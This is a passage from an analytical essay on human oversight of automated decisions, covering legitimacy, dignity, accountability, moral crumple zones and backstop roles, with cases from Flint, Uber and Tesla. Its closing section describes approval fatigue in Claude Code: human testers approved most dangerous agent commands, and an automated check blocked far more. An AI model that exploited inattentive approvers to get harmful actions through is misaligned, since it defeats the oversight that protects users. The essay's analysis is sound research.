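Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision as rightful, or that the decision-maker was entitled to make it in that way. Perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people decide, though they were much worse at finding the pipes. The change may have made residents more confident, but it gave them a worse service.

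Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They infer that a human might make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons were accurate. They add in a footnote that perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it than on who decided. An agency that wanted claimants to accept its decisions might therefore gain more by giving up third-party data than by hiring a reviewer.

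In-Mind reports a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. Both people affected by the decisions and members of the public who imagined such uses felt this way. The review lists several assumptions that may explain the effect, and the table shows what would have to be true for each assumption to justify trust.

| What people assume about the human | When this justifies more trust |
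|---|---|
| She will prevent bad outcomes | She removes more errors than she adds |
| She will consider individual circumstances | She has the time and information to learn about them |
| A good argument could change her mind | She has the power to change the result |
| She can explain the decision | She knows what produced it |
| Someone will answer for mistakes | The organisation will not simply blame her for things she could not control |

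A patient at In-Mind's imaginary hospital cannot tell whether any of these conditions holds. The patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor cannot explain it and has no authority to change it. In-Mind adds that a purely symbolic human can make a process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone. That familiarity is not a reason to trust the process. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors contribute anything has to measure what they do, because a survey of patients would not separate warranted trust from unwarranted trust.

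Acceptance may also be temporary. In-Mind predicts that attitudes will shift as people get used to AI, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may one day call for AI to make government decisions. An agency that kept reviewers only to reassure people would then have no reason to keep them, but claimants would still need true reasons for the decisions they wanted to dispute.

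### Being treated as an object

The dignitary argument begins with objectification, which means treating a person as a thing. Crootof and colleagues cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who distinguishes seven forms: using people as tools, denying their autonomy, ignoring their feelings and experience, and treating them as inert, as interchangeable, as open to violation, or as property.

Several of these forms fit an automated debt letter. The software treats claimants with the same figures as interchangeable and ignores what the debt will do to them. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave worries that a person's "data shadow" could come to count for more than the person. Mireille Hildebrandt, another legal scholar, adds that the same person's data can support different pictures of them, depending on the calculation. The fruit picker looks like she is hiding income when her earnings are averaged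 over the year, but she looks honest when they are assessed month by month. Part of the indignity is that she has no chance to insist on the monthly calculation.

A clerk who applied the averaging rule by hand, without considering her circumstances, would treat her the same way. The dignitary argument therefore has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a decision is respectful because a human makes it. In the weak form, humans protect dignity through actions such as considering the person's circumstances, listening and letting them contest the result.

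Suppose a machine asked the fruit picker about her work, listened to her objections and changed its decision when she was right. That would satisfy someone who held only the weak form, but someone who held the strong form would still think that she deserved to deal with a person.

### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) defends a version of the strong form. She argues that leaving some decisions to an AI would be unjust even if human experts agreed with the result.

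Susienka starts from the duties that judges have to defendants and doctors have to patients. Defendants and patients are entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. Susienka holds that when a decision could take away someone's liberty or life, this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight". That person has to endorse the judgement for this particular individual, aware of what it will mean for that individual's life. An AI cannot do this, in her view, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A doctor who merely reports the AI's conclusion has not done it either.

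This concern is separate from the question of who will answer for mistakes, because Susienka stipulates that there has been no mistake. She also thinks people who hand over hard decisions harm their own dignity. They lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society, which the philosopher John Dewey considered essential to democracy. If software applies the law, perhaps nobody will ask whether the law is just, as a judge who has to impose a harsh sentence might.

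Susienka objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, but overstates the point by claiming that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. A doctor's prognosis also depends on what happened to other patients, and it would be strange to call it uninformative. Huq points out that designers can give a machine evidence about the individual, while human judges often rely on generalisations. Human and machine judgement therefore differ at most in degree on this point.

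Susienka's central claim does not need this step, and it requires more than the simple strong form does. A human judge who reads out a recommended sentence without thinking about the defendant still has not borne the moral weight. She doubts that letting officials override an AI would be enough, because they would face pressure to go along with it. Her argument therefore supports having people make the gravest decisions themselves, with enough time to take them seriously, rather than just adding their signatures to automated decisions.

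It is also easier to accept while the human and the machine reach the same answers, since respecting the person then takes only extra time and money. If the AI were more accurate, leaving the decision to a person would mean that some patients missed a treatment they should have had. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She mentions people who have suffered from bias and would prefer a machine, and she wants public deliberation to settle where a human decision is required.

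### The case against a right to a human decision

Some critics reject the strong form. Crootof and colleagues report that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky called this view of automation, on which people deserve to be treated as fellow persons, "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Zarsky holds that assurances that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination can do much to protect dignity. This relies heavily on the parts of dignity that are easiest to measure. A claimant given such assurances would know that the agency generally treated people like her well, but she would not know whether anyone would listen if it had made a mistake in her case.

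Huq's objection is more detailed. He considers whether people should have a right to a human decision, which European data-protection law grants in a limited form, and examines four possible grounds for it. They are the accuracy of decisions overall, the interest of the person affected in taking part and giving reasons, the need for the state to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and the wider effects on society. He finds that none of them supports a general right. (Susienka cites him as an advocate of such a right, but he argues against it.)

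Huq questions the assumption that people feel more respected when a human decides their case. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, judge the person within minutes and perhaps take a dislike to them. A decision by an impersonal machine might be kinder. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a human presence is enough to show respect, but a weaker reply to Susienka, who would agree that the stranger has failed to show it and would want a better official.

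On giving reasons, Huq considers an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. It seems obvious that everyone should have access to such a person. Huq gives several reasons for doubt:

- People with money, education or confidence are more likely to appeal than people with good grounds. The official then hears true and false stories and cannot easily tell them apart.
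- Each wrongly reversed refusal has a cost, for instance when the money could have gone to someone in need.
- Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, nothing else the person says can properly change the result.
- If the software lacks an important piece of information, adding it will help everyone, whereas an appeal helps one person and may delay the repair.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would cover due process, privacy and equality. But he would not let machines make morally charged judgements.

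The fourth point is right about the fruit picker, since changing the calculation would spare everyone in her position. But the agency has to learn about the problem first, and complaints from seasonal workers are an obvious way. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in a system. The third point applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The fruit picker is saying that the agency has the facts about her winter earnings wrong, not asking for an exception to the law, and a strict rule makes those facts more important.

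Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, shares Huq's general view and finds it puzzling that lawmakers are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in areas such as health care and transport. This makes more sense if people want not only accuracy but also reasons and respect, which matter more to them when they have more to lose. Lawmakers who want these things should still say so, and check that the human they require can provide them.

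### Context, voice and contestation

The weak form of the dignitary argument depends on what humans can do for the person affected. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) emphasises empathy. In its example, a teacher notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to the student and discovers an undiagnosed illness or a sibling who needs care. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange a different kind of assessment. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise the student without taking those circumstances into account.

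The teacher helps by asking a question that was not on any form, and by having permission to act on the answer. Empathy alone would not have spared the student a failing grade. Similarly, a kind caseworker at the benefits agency with thirty files to finish and no discretion cannot do much for the fruit picker. Corrêa and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act only partly supports the aims they associate with human oversight, and the gaps they identify include a lack of rules for organisations.

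Contestation offers the person affected more than empathy does, because it lets them challenge the decision and perhaps overturn it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the usual reason for allowing appeals to a human: people can respond to new arguments and information in ways a mechanical process cannot. It also warns that human review tends to add mistakes.

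The contrast with a mechanical process is now less sharp. The agency's matching software cannot process a letter about the fruit harvest, but a language model can process it, send a request for pay slips and draft a new decision. The weak form therefore gives people a role only while they do these things better than software, or while claimants have no other way to check how the software handled their arguments. The second condition may last longer than the first, given the evidence on faithfulness, because a model's reply might courteously address each of the fruit picker's points and still leave out the reason she was refused.

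An appeal can work only if the claimant knows the real grounds for the decision, can reach a person or system with the power to change it, and can do so before the agency takes the money. Having a reviewer sign the original letter does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

### A prison sentence, a missile and a signed refusal

The case for a human decider is strongest in sentencing. A sentence may depend partly on a prediction about reoffending, but it also expresses a judgement about how much punishment someone deserves. Huq would let machines make some of the predictions, though his exception for morally charged judgements seems to leave the decision about deserved punishment to a person. Susienka would want the judge to endorse the sentence as a whole.

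Human discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies found wider racial disparities. A defendant who receives a longer sentence because of the judge's temperament may not feel respected, even though a human made the decision. Courts can reduce this problem without removing the judge, for example by requiring written reasons for any departure from the guidelines and publishing comparisons between judges.

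Intercepting a missile is the opposite case, because the people beneath it want the system to fire in time. Requiring a human to approve each interception would show them no extra respect and might get them killed. But if the object on the radar might be an airliner, its passengers would also be decision subjects, and they would have a strong claim that someone should consider whether to shoot, if there was time. So before deciding whether dignity requires a human, one has to ask whom the decision could affect, including when the system has misidentified its target.

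The third case is a refusal of benefits that a caseworker signs without reading. Taken literally, the strong form allows this, because a human made the final decision. But nobody has borne the weight of the decision by Susienka's standard, and nobody has listened to the claimant or considered her circumstances, as the weak form requires. If the caseworker adds a paragraph of reasons from the software's draft, she cannot vouch for those reasons either.

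The signature may also do harm, because a claimant who believes a person has already considered her case may see little point in appealing. She might be better off with an openly automated refusal that listed the figures and the rule behind it, and gave a phone number for a caseworker who had time to listen and the power to change the decision.

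## Accountability for the decision

A caseworker who signs a refusal without reading it still gives the claimant the name of somebody to hold accountable. Crootof and colleagues connect the accountability role with a fear that people will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to escape responsibility for the results. With a human in the loop, someone is meant to be "legally liable, morally responsible, or otherwise accountable". A caseworker may be one of these without being the others.

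### Explaining, answering, being to blame and paying

Explaining a decision means saying what produced it. Answering for it means facing questions from someone entitled to ask them, and defending the decision or putting it right. A person deserves blame if they did wrong without a good excuse, and pays if they bear the cost of the harm. A careless driver who hits a cyclist may explain, answer, deserve blame and pay, but each can also happen without the others.

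The agency's spokesperson explains debts all day. Nobody expects her to defend them, blames her for them or sends her the bill.

Suppose parliament summons the agency's new director over letters the agency sent under her predecessor. She has to answer for them, although she had no part in them, would need an engineer to explain the software, and will pay nothing herself.

A caseworker who signs forty letters without reading them so she can go home early is blameworthy even if all forty happen to be correct. In that case there is no harm to compensate, and probably nobody will ever ask her about the letters.

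Finally, the software vendor's insurer may compensate a claimant who lost her flat over a false debt, even though the insurer did nothing wrong and took no part in the decision.

An agency that prints a caseworker's name on every letter has named someone to answer for the decision, at least in form. Claimants may still be unable to get an explanation, and few caseworkers could afford to compensate them.

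### Two minutes a file

Crootof and colleagues hold that a human in the loop might legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. These conditions suit blame better than compensation, since an insurer can fairly pay for harm without meeting any of them.

Suppose the caseworker has two minutes for each file, or 210 files in a seven-hour day. She has the power to stop any letter, but less power in practice if her manager reprimands her for dismissing flags. Her training gives her the judgement she needs. Her screen shows the claimant's name and date of birth, the same details from the employer, and the two income totals.

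If the software has matched the claimant to a stranger with the same name, the dates of birth will differ. The reviewer can see this in ten seconds, so it is fair to blame her for signing. But if the software has spread a fruit picker's summer earnings over the whole year, the totals will not show it, and she would have to ring the employer. At two minutes a file, a ten-minute call takes the time allotted to five files. She could make two calls in every twenty files by giving the other eighteen about 67 seconds each, but she can't see from her screen which two claimants to choose. The blame for the fruit picker's letter belongs mainly to whoever set the two-minute limit and whoever chose the calculation.

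The conditions therefore have to hold for the particular mistake, so she can be responsible for one bad letter and not for the next. If she knows that she cannot check for seasonal work and never mentions it, she deserves some blame for her silence, though less if colleagues who complained lost their jobs.

Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list, by Sterz and others, of what effective oversight requires: understanding of the system, self-control, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the goals of the oversight. Fair blame does not require the last of these. A caseworker who dislikes foreigners and knowingly signs false demands against them is an ineffective overseer, but she is more blameworthy than a well-meaning colleague who signs the same demands by mistake.

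Aviation regulators have quantified the time condition. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, describe US guidance under which an autopilot must leave the pilot three seconds to respond to a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second during take-off and landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure. Time also helps little without information. The pilots of the first Boeing 737 Max to crash did not know about the software that was pushing the plane's nose down.

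### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create this "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. A learning machine keeps changing in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Some of the harm it does is therefore not their responsibility, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

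The first step is the weak point, because a hospital that buys an unpredictable diagnostic program has chosen to take a risk. It can be to blame for that choice even if it could not have known which patient would suffer. Some of the gap remains, since a patient's death may be nobody's fault if the hospital tested the program thoroughly and had good reason to use it. But the same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient. Even when nobody is to blame, lawmakers can make the seller compensate victims.

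Gaps in responsibility can also arise with simple software. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no one person seems responsible. Michigan's practice of averaging wages was predictable, but it took managers, programmers and examiners to turn it into tens of thousands of fraud findings. Adding a reviewer may give the public someone to blame, but it also increases the number of people involved in the decision.

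### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to avoid such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). "Meaningful human control" was already a popular demand in the debate on autonomous weapons, but few people had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility.

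The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The agency's reason for demanding money is that a claimant received too much. A system that tracked this reason would write to the fruit picker if she had been overpaid and leave her alone if she had not. The software instead responds to her averaged earnings, so tracking fails in her case if nobody catches the mistake.

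The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. The software's designer knows how the averaging works but may regard it as a technical detail that the agency will answer for. The caseworker expects the blame but does not know about the averaging. Neither person meets both requirements, so tracing fails too.

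If the agency taught her about the averaging and showed her monthly earnings, both conditions might hold, because the system includes the people who work in it. But neither condition strictly requires a human in the loop, since well-designed software with an informed and accountable manager could satisfy both. A system could also fail both conditions even if a reviewer checked every file.

The main difficulty is whose reasons count. The claimant wants no false demands, the agency wants to recover money cheaply, and a minister may want to look tough on fraud. Software that sends out far too many letters could track the minister's reasons very well. A defender can reply that the theory describes what control is and leaves politics to settle who should have it. That is reasonable, but it means that a company cannot justify its system merely by showing that the system does what somebody wanted.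 (Another philosopher, Jovana Davidovic, would first ask what purpose the control serves.)

### Liability sponges and moral crumple zones

When many people share control over an outcome, the person closest to it often gets the blame. Elish and Hwang found this pattern in aviation. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this whether pilots used the autopilot, left it off or acted on faulty information from it. In one case, a small plane crashed after flying into the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not engaging an autopilot that would have adjusted for the turbulence. In another, a crew had allegedly switched off an autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual had warned that this could happen.

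Elish and Hwang call such an operator a "liability sponge", a single person who absorbs the liability for actions that many people and machines contributed to. Manufacturers lost some cases, but plaintiffs needed evidence of a malfunction, and crashes tend to destroy that evidence.

Elish later introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. This one did, so under those rules the crew was the only part of the system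 that could have malfunctioned.

"Liability sponge" describes where liability collects, and "moral crumple zone" describes whom or what this protects. Elish used the second term for operators with limited control who take blame that belongs elsewhere. Crootof and colleagues widen it to include people who are rightly held responsible. The wider version seems more useful. A caseworker who ignored two different dates of birth deserves a reprimand, but if the agency then closes the matter without asking why its software matches people by name, her punishment has protected the software. If investigators instead blame a caseworker for an error she could not have seen, but also make the agency repair the software, she is a liability sponge but not a moral crumple zone, because blaming her has not shielded anything.

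Moral crumple zones are more likely when a dramatic accident makes the news at once and the operator appears to have been in control. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did not produce one in the 1980s, when it gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

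### The USS *John S. McCain*

In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had seen the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed on a touch-screen console, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. The crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second sailor's console too, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The second sailor then slowed one propeller but not the other, which helped swing the ship into the tanker's path.

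The captain could have put a larger and more experienced team on the bridge before entering a crowded strait, as his officers had advised. The Navy could have trained the crew properly or bought controls that made it obvious who was steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the main cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It also criticised the crew and a backup mode that let one console take over the steering from another.

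The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, forfeited some pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system also pleaded guilty and lost a rank. The captain was more than a liability sponge, because he had real authority and had made a bad decision. By naval tradition, a captain also answers for everything aboard. Blaming him did not protect the technology for long, since the Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

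### The Uber test car

The driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber could probably have prevented it too. Elish notes that Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own safety features, and that its emergency braking would have been expected to stop the car in time. Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one some months earlier. The NTSB gave the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly and failing to supervise its drivers.

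Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. They are right about the criminal case but overstate their point about civil liability, because Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. Uber paid without having to defend itself in court, and the driver was held responsible for a workflow that someone else had designed. She fits the wider idea of a moral crumple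 zone, because she deserved some of the blame and her prosecution drew attention away from others who shared it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

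*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that sent the case to trial, sets out what each side could have done. McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about eleven seconds at the speed he was driving. He had pressed the accelerator to override Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on such roads, and he accepted that stopping was his job. He therefore had the power, information, judgement and time to avoid the crash.

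Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the company let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or brake. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned the car. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

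According to the ruling, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Over the previous three months, Tesla was arguably better placed, because it had 23 records of one driver's inattention and could have locked him out for longer. But the plaintiffs' expert conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

Tesla had aired a commercial that described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but it is an unusually frank description of a human whose only role is accountability.

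In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the company's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total. McGee was not part of the trial because he had already settled, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*.

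A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against the punitive damages on the grounds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The driver's larger share of responsibility does not rule out punishing Tesla, because two parties can both behave badly enough to deserve punishment. The size of the award is easier to challenge. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in July 2026.

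Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a fatal crash in 2023 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026) and another over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A settlement compensates the family, but usually nobody has to explain the crash in public. The *Benavides* jury did see internal evidence, though some of it was hard to obtain. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A company that holds the only record of a crash can make it very hard for anyone else to assign responsibility.

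### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the *Benavides* jurors were following a common pattern when they put most of the responsibility on the driver. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more than the machine.

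Experiments with people eligible for jury service had similar results. They involved machines that hand control to a human, sometimes so late that the human probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. Participants still held the human mostly responsible, whether they were asked about fault, cause, legal liability or moral failure. This is worrying because the four judgments should differ in such cases, since someone can be the last link in the chain of causes without having done anything wrong.

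However, participants in Franklin, Awad and Lagnado's (2021) *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* blamed a car that drove itself more than one that a human drove. The two findings are compatible. When a machine acts alone, there is nobody else in the car to blame, but when a human shares control, people seem to focus on what the human failed to do. A company might therefore reduce its own share of the blame by adding a human who can do very little.

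These experiments used short descriptions of invented crashes, whereas real jurors hear evidence for weeks and discuss it with one another. The *Benavides* jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to the manufacturer. Who the victim was may also affect how jurors assign blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party.

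If jurors tend to excuse machines that share control, lawmakers should not rely on lawsuits alone to make manufacturers careful. A proposal in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology would require developers to show that their systems are technically robust, monitor them after release, and report failures. These duties would apply before there is any injury to blame on a driver.

### Does explaining a system make responsibility harder to assign?

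Chiodo and colleagues, who prefer programs that consult the human throughout, argue that designers face an unavoidable trade-off. A long exchange turns one large black box into several smaller ones, but it also mixes the human's contributions with the program's, which makes it harder to tell which of them led to a bad result. A single sign-off at the end keeps the human's part clear but leaves the program's opaque.

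Suppose a bank's software asks a loan officer twelve questions about an applicant and then refuses the loan. The log shows that the officer described the applicant's income as unstable. The bank could test whether this answer mattered by changing it to "stable" and running the program again. In the model Chiodo and colleagues use, the program is deterministic, so the same answers always produce the same result. Rerunning the program works well for the twelfth answer. But if the bank changes the second answer, the program may ask questions that the officer never answered, and someone has to guess what she would have said. Two of her answers might also each have been enough for a refusal, so changing only one of them would make no difference.

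Long exchanges therefore do create this difficulty, but the trade-off is avoidable. The benefits agency's matching software requires only one signature, but both the software and the caseworker's contribution are easy to explain. A program's opacity depends on how its developers built it as well as on how often it requires human input.

Clear attribution can also be misleading. The Uber driver had only one task, so it was easy to say what she had failed to do. This made her easy to prosecute, but it did not show how much of the blame she deserved. If assigning responsibility means finding everyone who had the power, information, judgement and time to prevent the harm, a detailed log should usually help. It mainly makes it harder to name a single culprit.

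For cases where nobody can separate the contributions, Chiodo and colleagues look to British lawsuits over asbestos. Several employers had exposed the same workers, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused a worker's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament reversed this rule for mesothelioma, allowing victims to claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. This mattered because the others had often gone out of business.

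Parliament's version seems better for automated decisions too. A claimant who lost her flat over a false debt could recover everything from the benefits agency without proving what the designer, the manager and the caseworker each contributed. The agency could then pursue the software company for its share.

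## Backstop, friction, interface, job-preserving and symbolic roles

The remaining five roles that Crootof and colleagues list range from one that requires control of the system to one that requires no power at all. In a resilience role, the human must be able to take over the system or stop it, as a pilot must to pull a plane out of a dive. In a friction role, the human only has to take time. An interface passes information between people and the system, and a "warm body" role preserves a human job. A stand-in, such as an official whose job exists so that a minister can mention her in parliament, only has to be there.

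### Why people take over badly

In a resilience role, the human is a backstop for a system that has broken down, as when the caseworker notices that the payroll feed has doubled everyone's earnings and has the letters stopped. Dropping a false flag is correction instead, because she is fixing one result of software that is working as its designers intended.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why backstops often fail. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand.

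An operator who has only watched screens for two years is likely to be less able to take control in an emergency. She loses the fine timing of manual control and may set the process swinging back and forth around its target. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves fades, because people remember best what they use often. She also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing when the emergency begins. Operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that. She may not notice the emergency at all, since even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.

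An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slowly growing leak, the controller keeps the level normal by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level drops only once the valve is fully open, when there is little time left to act. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

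During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators had control of the plant but misunderstood its condition because some instruments were misleading and others were missing. No one had planned or trained for that kind of emergency. The accident persuaded the nuclear industry to study how people and machines affect each other instead of asking which had failed. US regulators later required some applicants for reactor permits to base their control room designs on research into human performance.

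The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about MCAS, so the training materials told pilots too little about it. Boeing had considered but rejected a warning light for one kind of MCAS failure. In later simulator tests, pilots used the wrong procedures for emergencies involving MCAS, and Boeing began to recommend simulator training.

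Both cases support Bainbridge's claim that someone who takes over suddenly has to act before understanding what is happening. Neither is mainly about skills that faded from disuse. The reactor operators lacked accurate information. The pilots had not been told about MCAS, and they would not have learned that it existed from more practice at flying by hand.

Her advice depends on how much time operators have and how much a shutdown would cost. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If operators have several minutes to work out what is wrong, they can shut it down by hand. If a failure does its damage within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the plant should not be built. For failures that are slower but still leave less than several minutes, operators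 can buy time with a manual response, provided they rehearse it thoroughly and often on a realistic simulator. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

The benefits agency is an easy case because its letters can wait a day. The software could stop itself whenever it flagged twice as many claimants as usual, and the caseworker could look for the cause the next morning. The agency would still need her to catch failures that didn't change the number of flags.

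A human backstop sometimes works, as it did in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was probably a false alarm and, against his orders, did not respond with force. Twenty minutes passed before he knew he was right. Some people conclude that operators should learn to distrust their machines, but Crootof and colleagues are more cautious, because distrust also leads people to reject good information. Petrov's case supports distrust only where acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic.

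### Slowing the system down

Petrov prevented a disaster by holding back, which is close to what the friction role requires. The most familiar example of this role is the box that website visitors tick to confirm they are not robots. The box requires a person's presence, but not their judgement, so that programs cannot complete transactions unattended.

Trade-by-trade approval works in a similar way. Suppose a faulty trading program sends a thousand bad orders a second, or 60,000 a minute. If a trader has to approve each order and takes five seconds to do so, only twelve go out in a minute. The rule limits the damage even if she approves every order without thinking.

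A cap of one order every five seconds would slow trading just as much without a trader. She adds only the chance that she will refuse an order or ask why the queue has grown so long. Since the "flash crash" of 2010, financial markets have also had tripwires that halt trading when algorithms behave unusually. A tripwire has little effect on an ordinary day, whereas human approval delays bad trades and good ones alike, such as a pension fund's attempt to sell before a price falls further. Approval makes more sense if the regulator wants to remove the advantage of speed itself. The rule would then have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

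Delay protects people when a wrong action is hard to undo and waiting makes nothing worse. A caseworker who reads thirty files a day protects claimants whom the software wrongly flags as owing money, since the agency loses little by asking for repayment a week later. If she also had to approve new claims, the same pace would harm an applicant who needed the money for rent. An agency should therefore decide separately for each type of decision whether it wants friction.

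### Approval fatigue

A person who slows a system down may keep approving its actions but stop looking at them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. By default, Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing software, used to prompt the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That could be because nearly all the commands are safe, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, which the company was about to make the default in place of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands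 (89%).

In the published counts, the automated check and the tester both caught 137 of the commands, the check alone caught 800, the tester alone caught six, and neither caught 110. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

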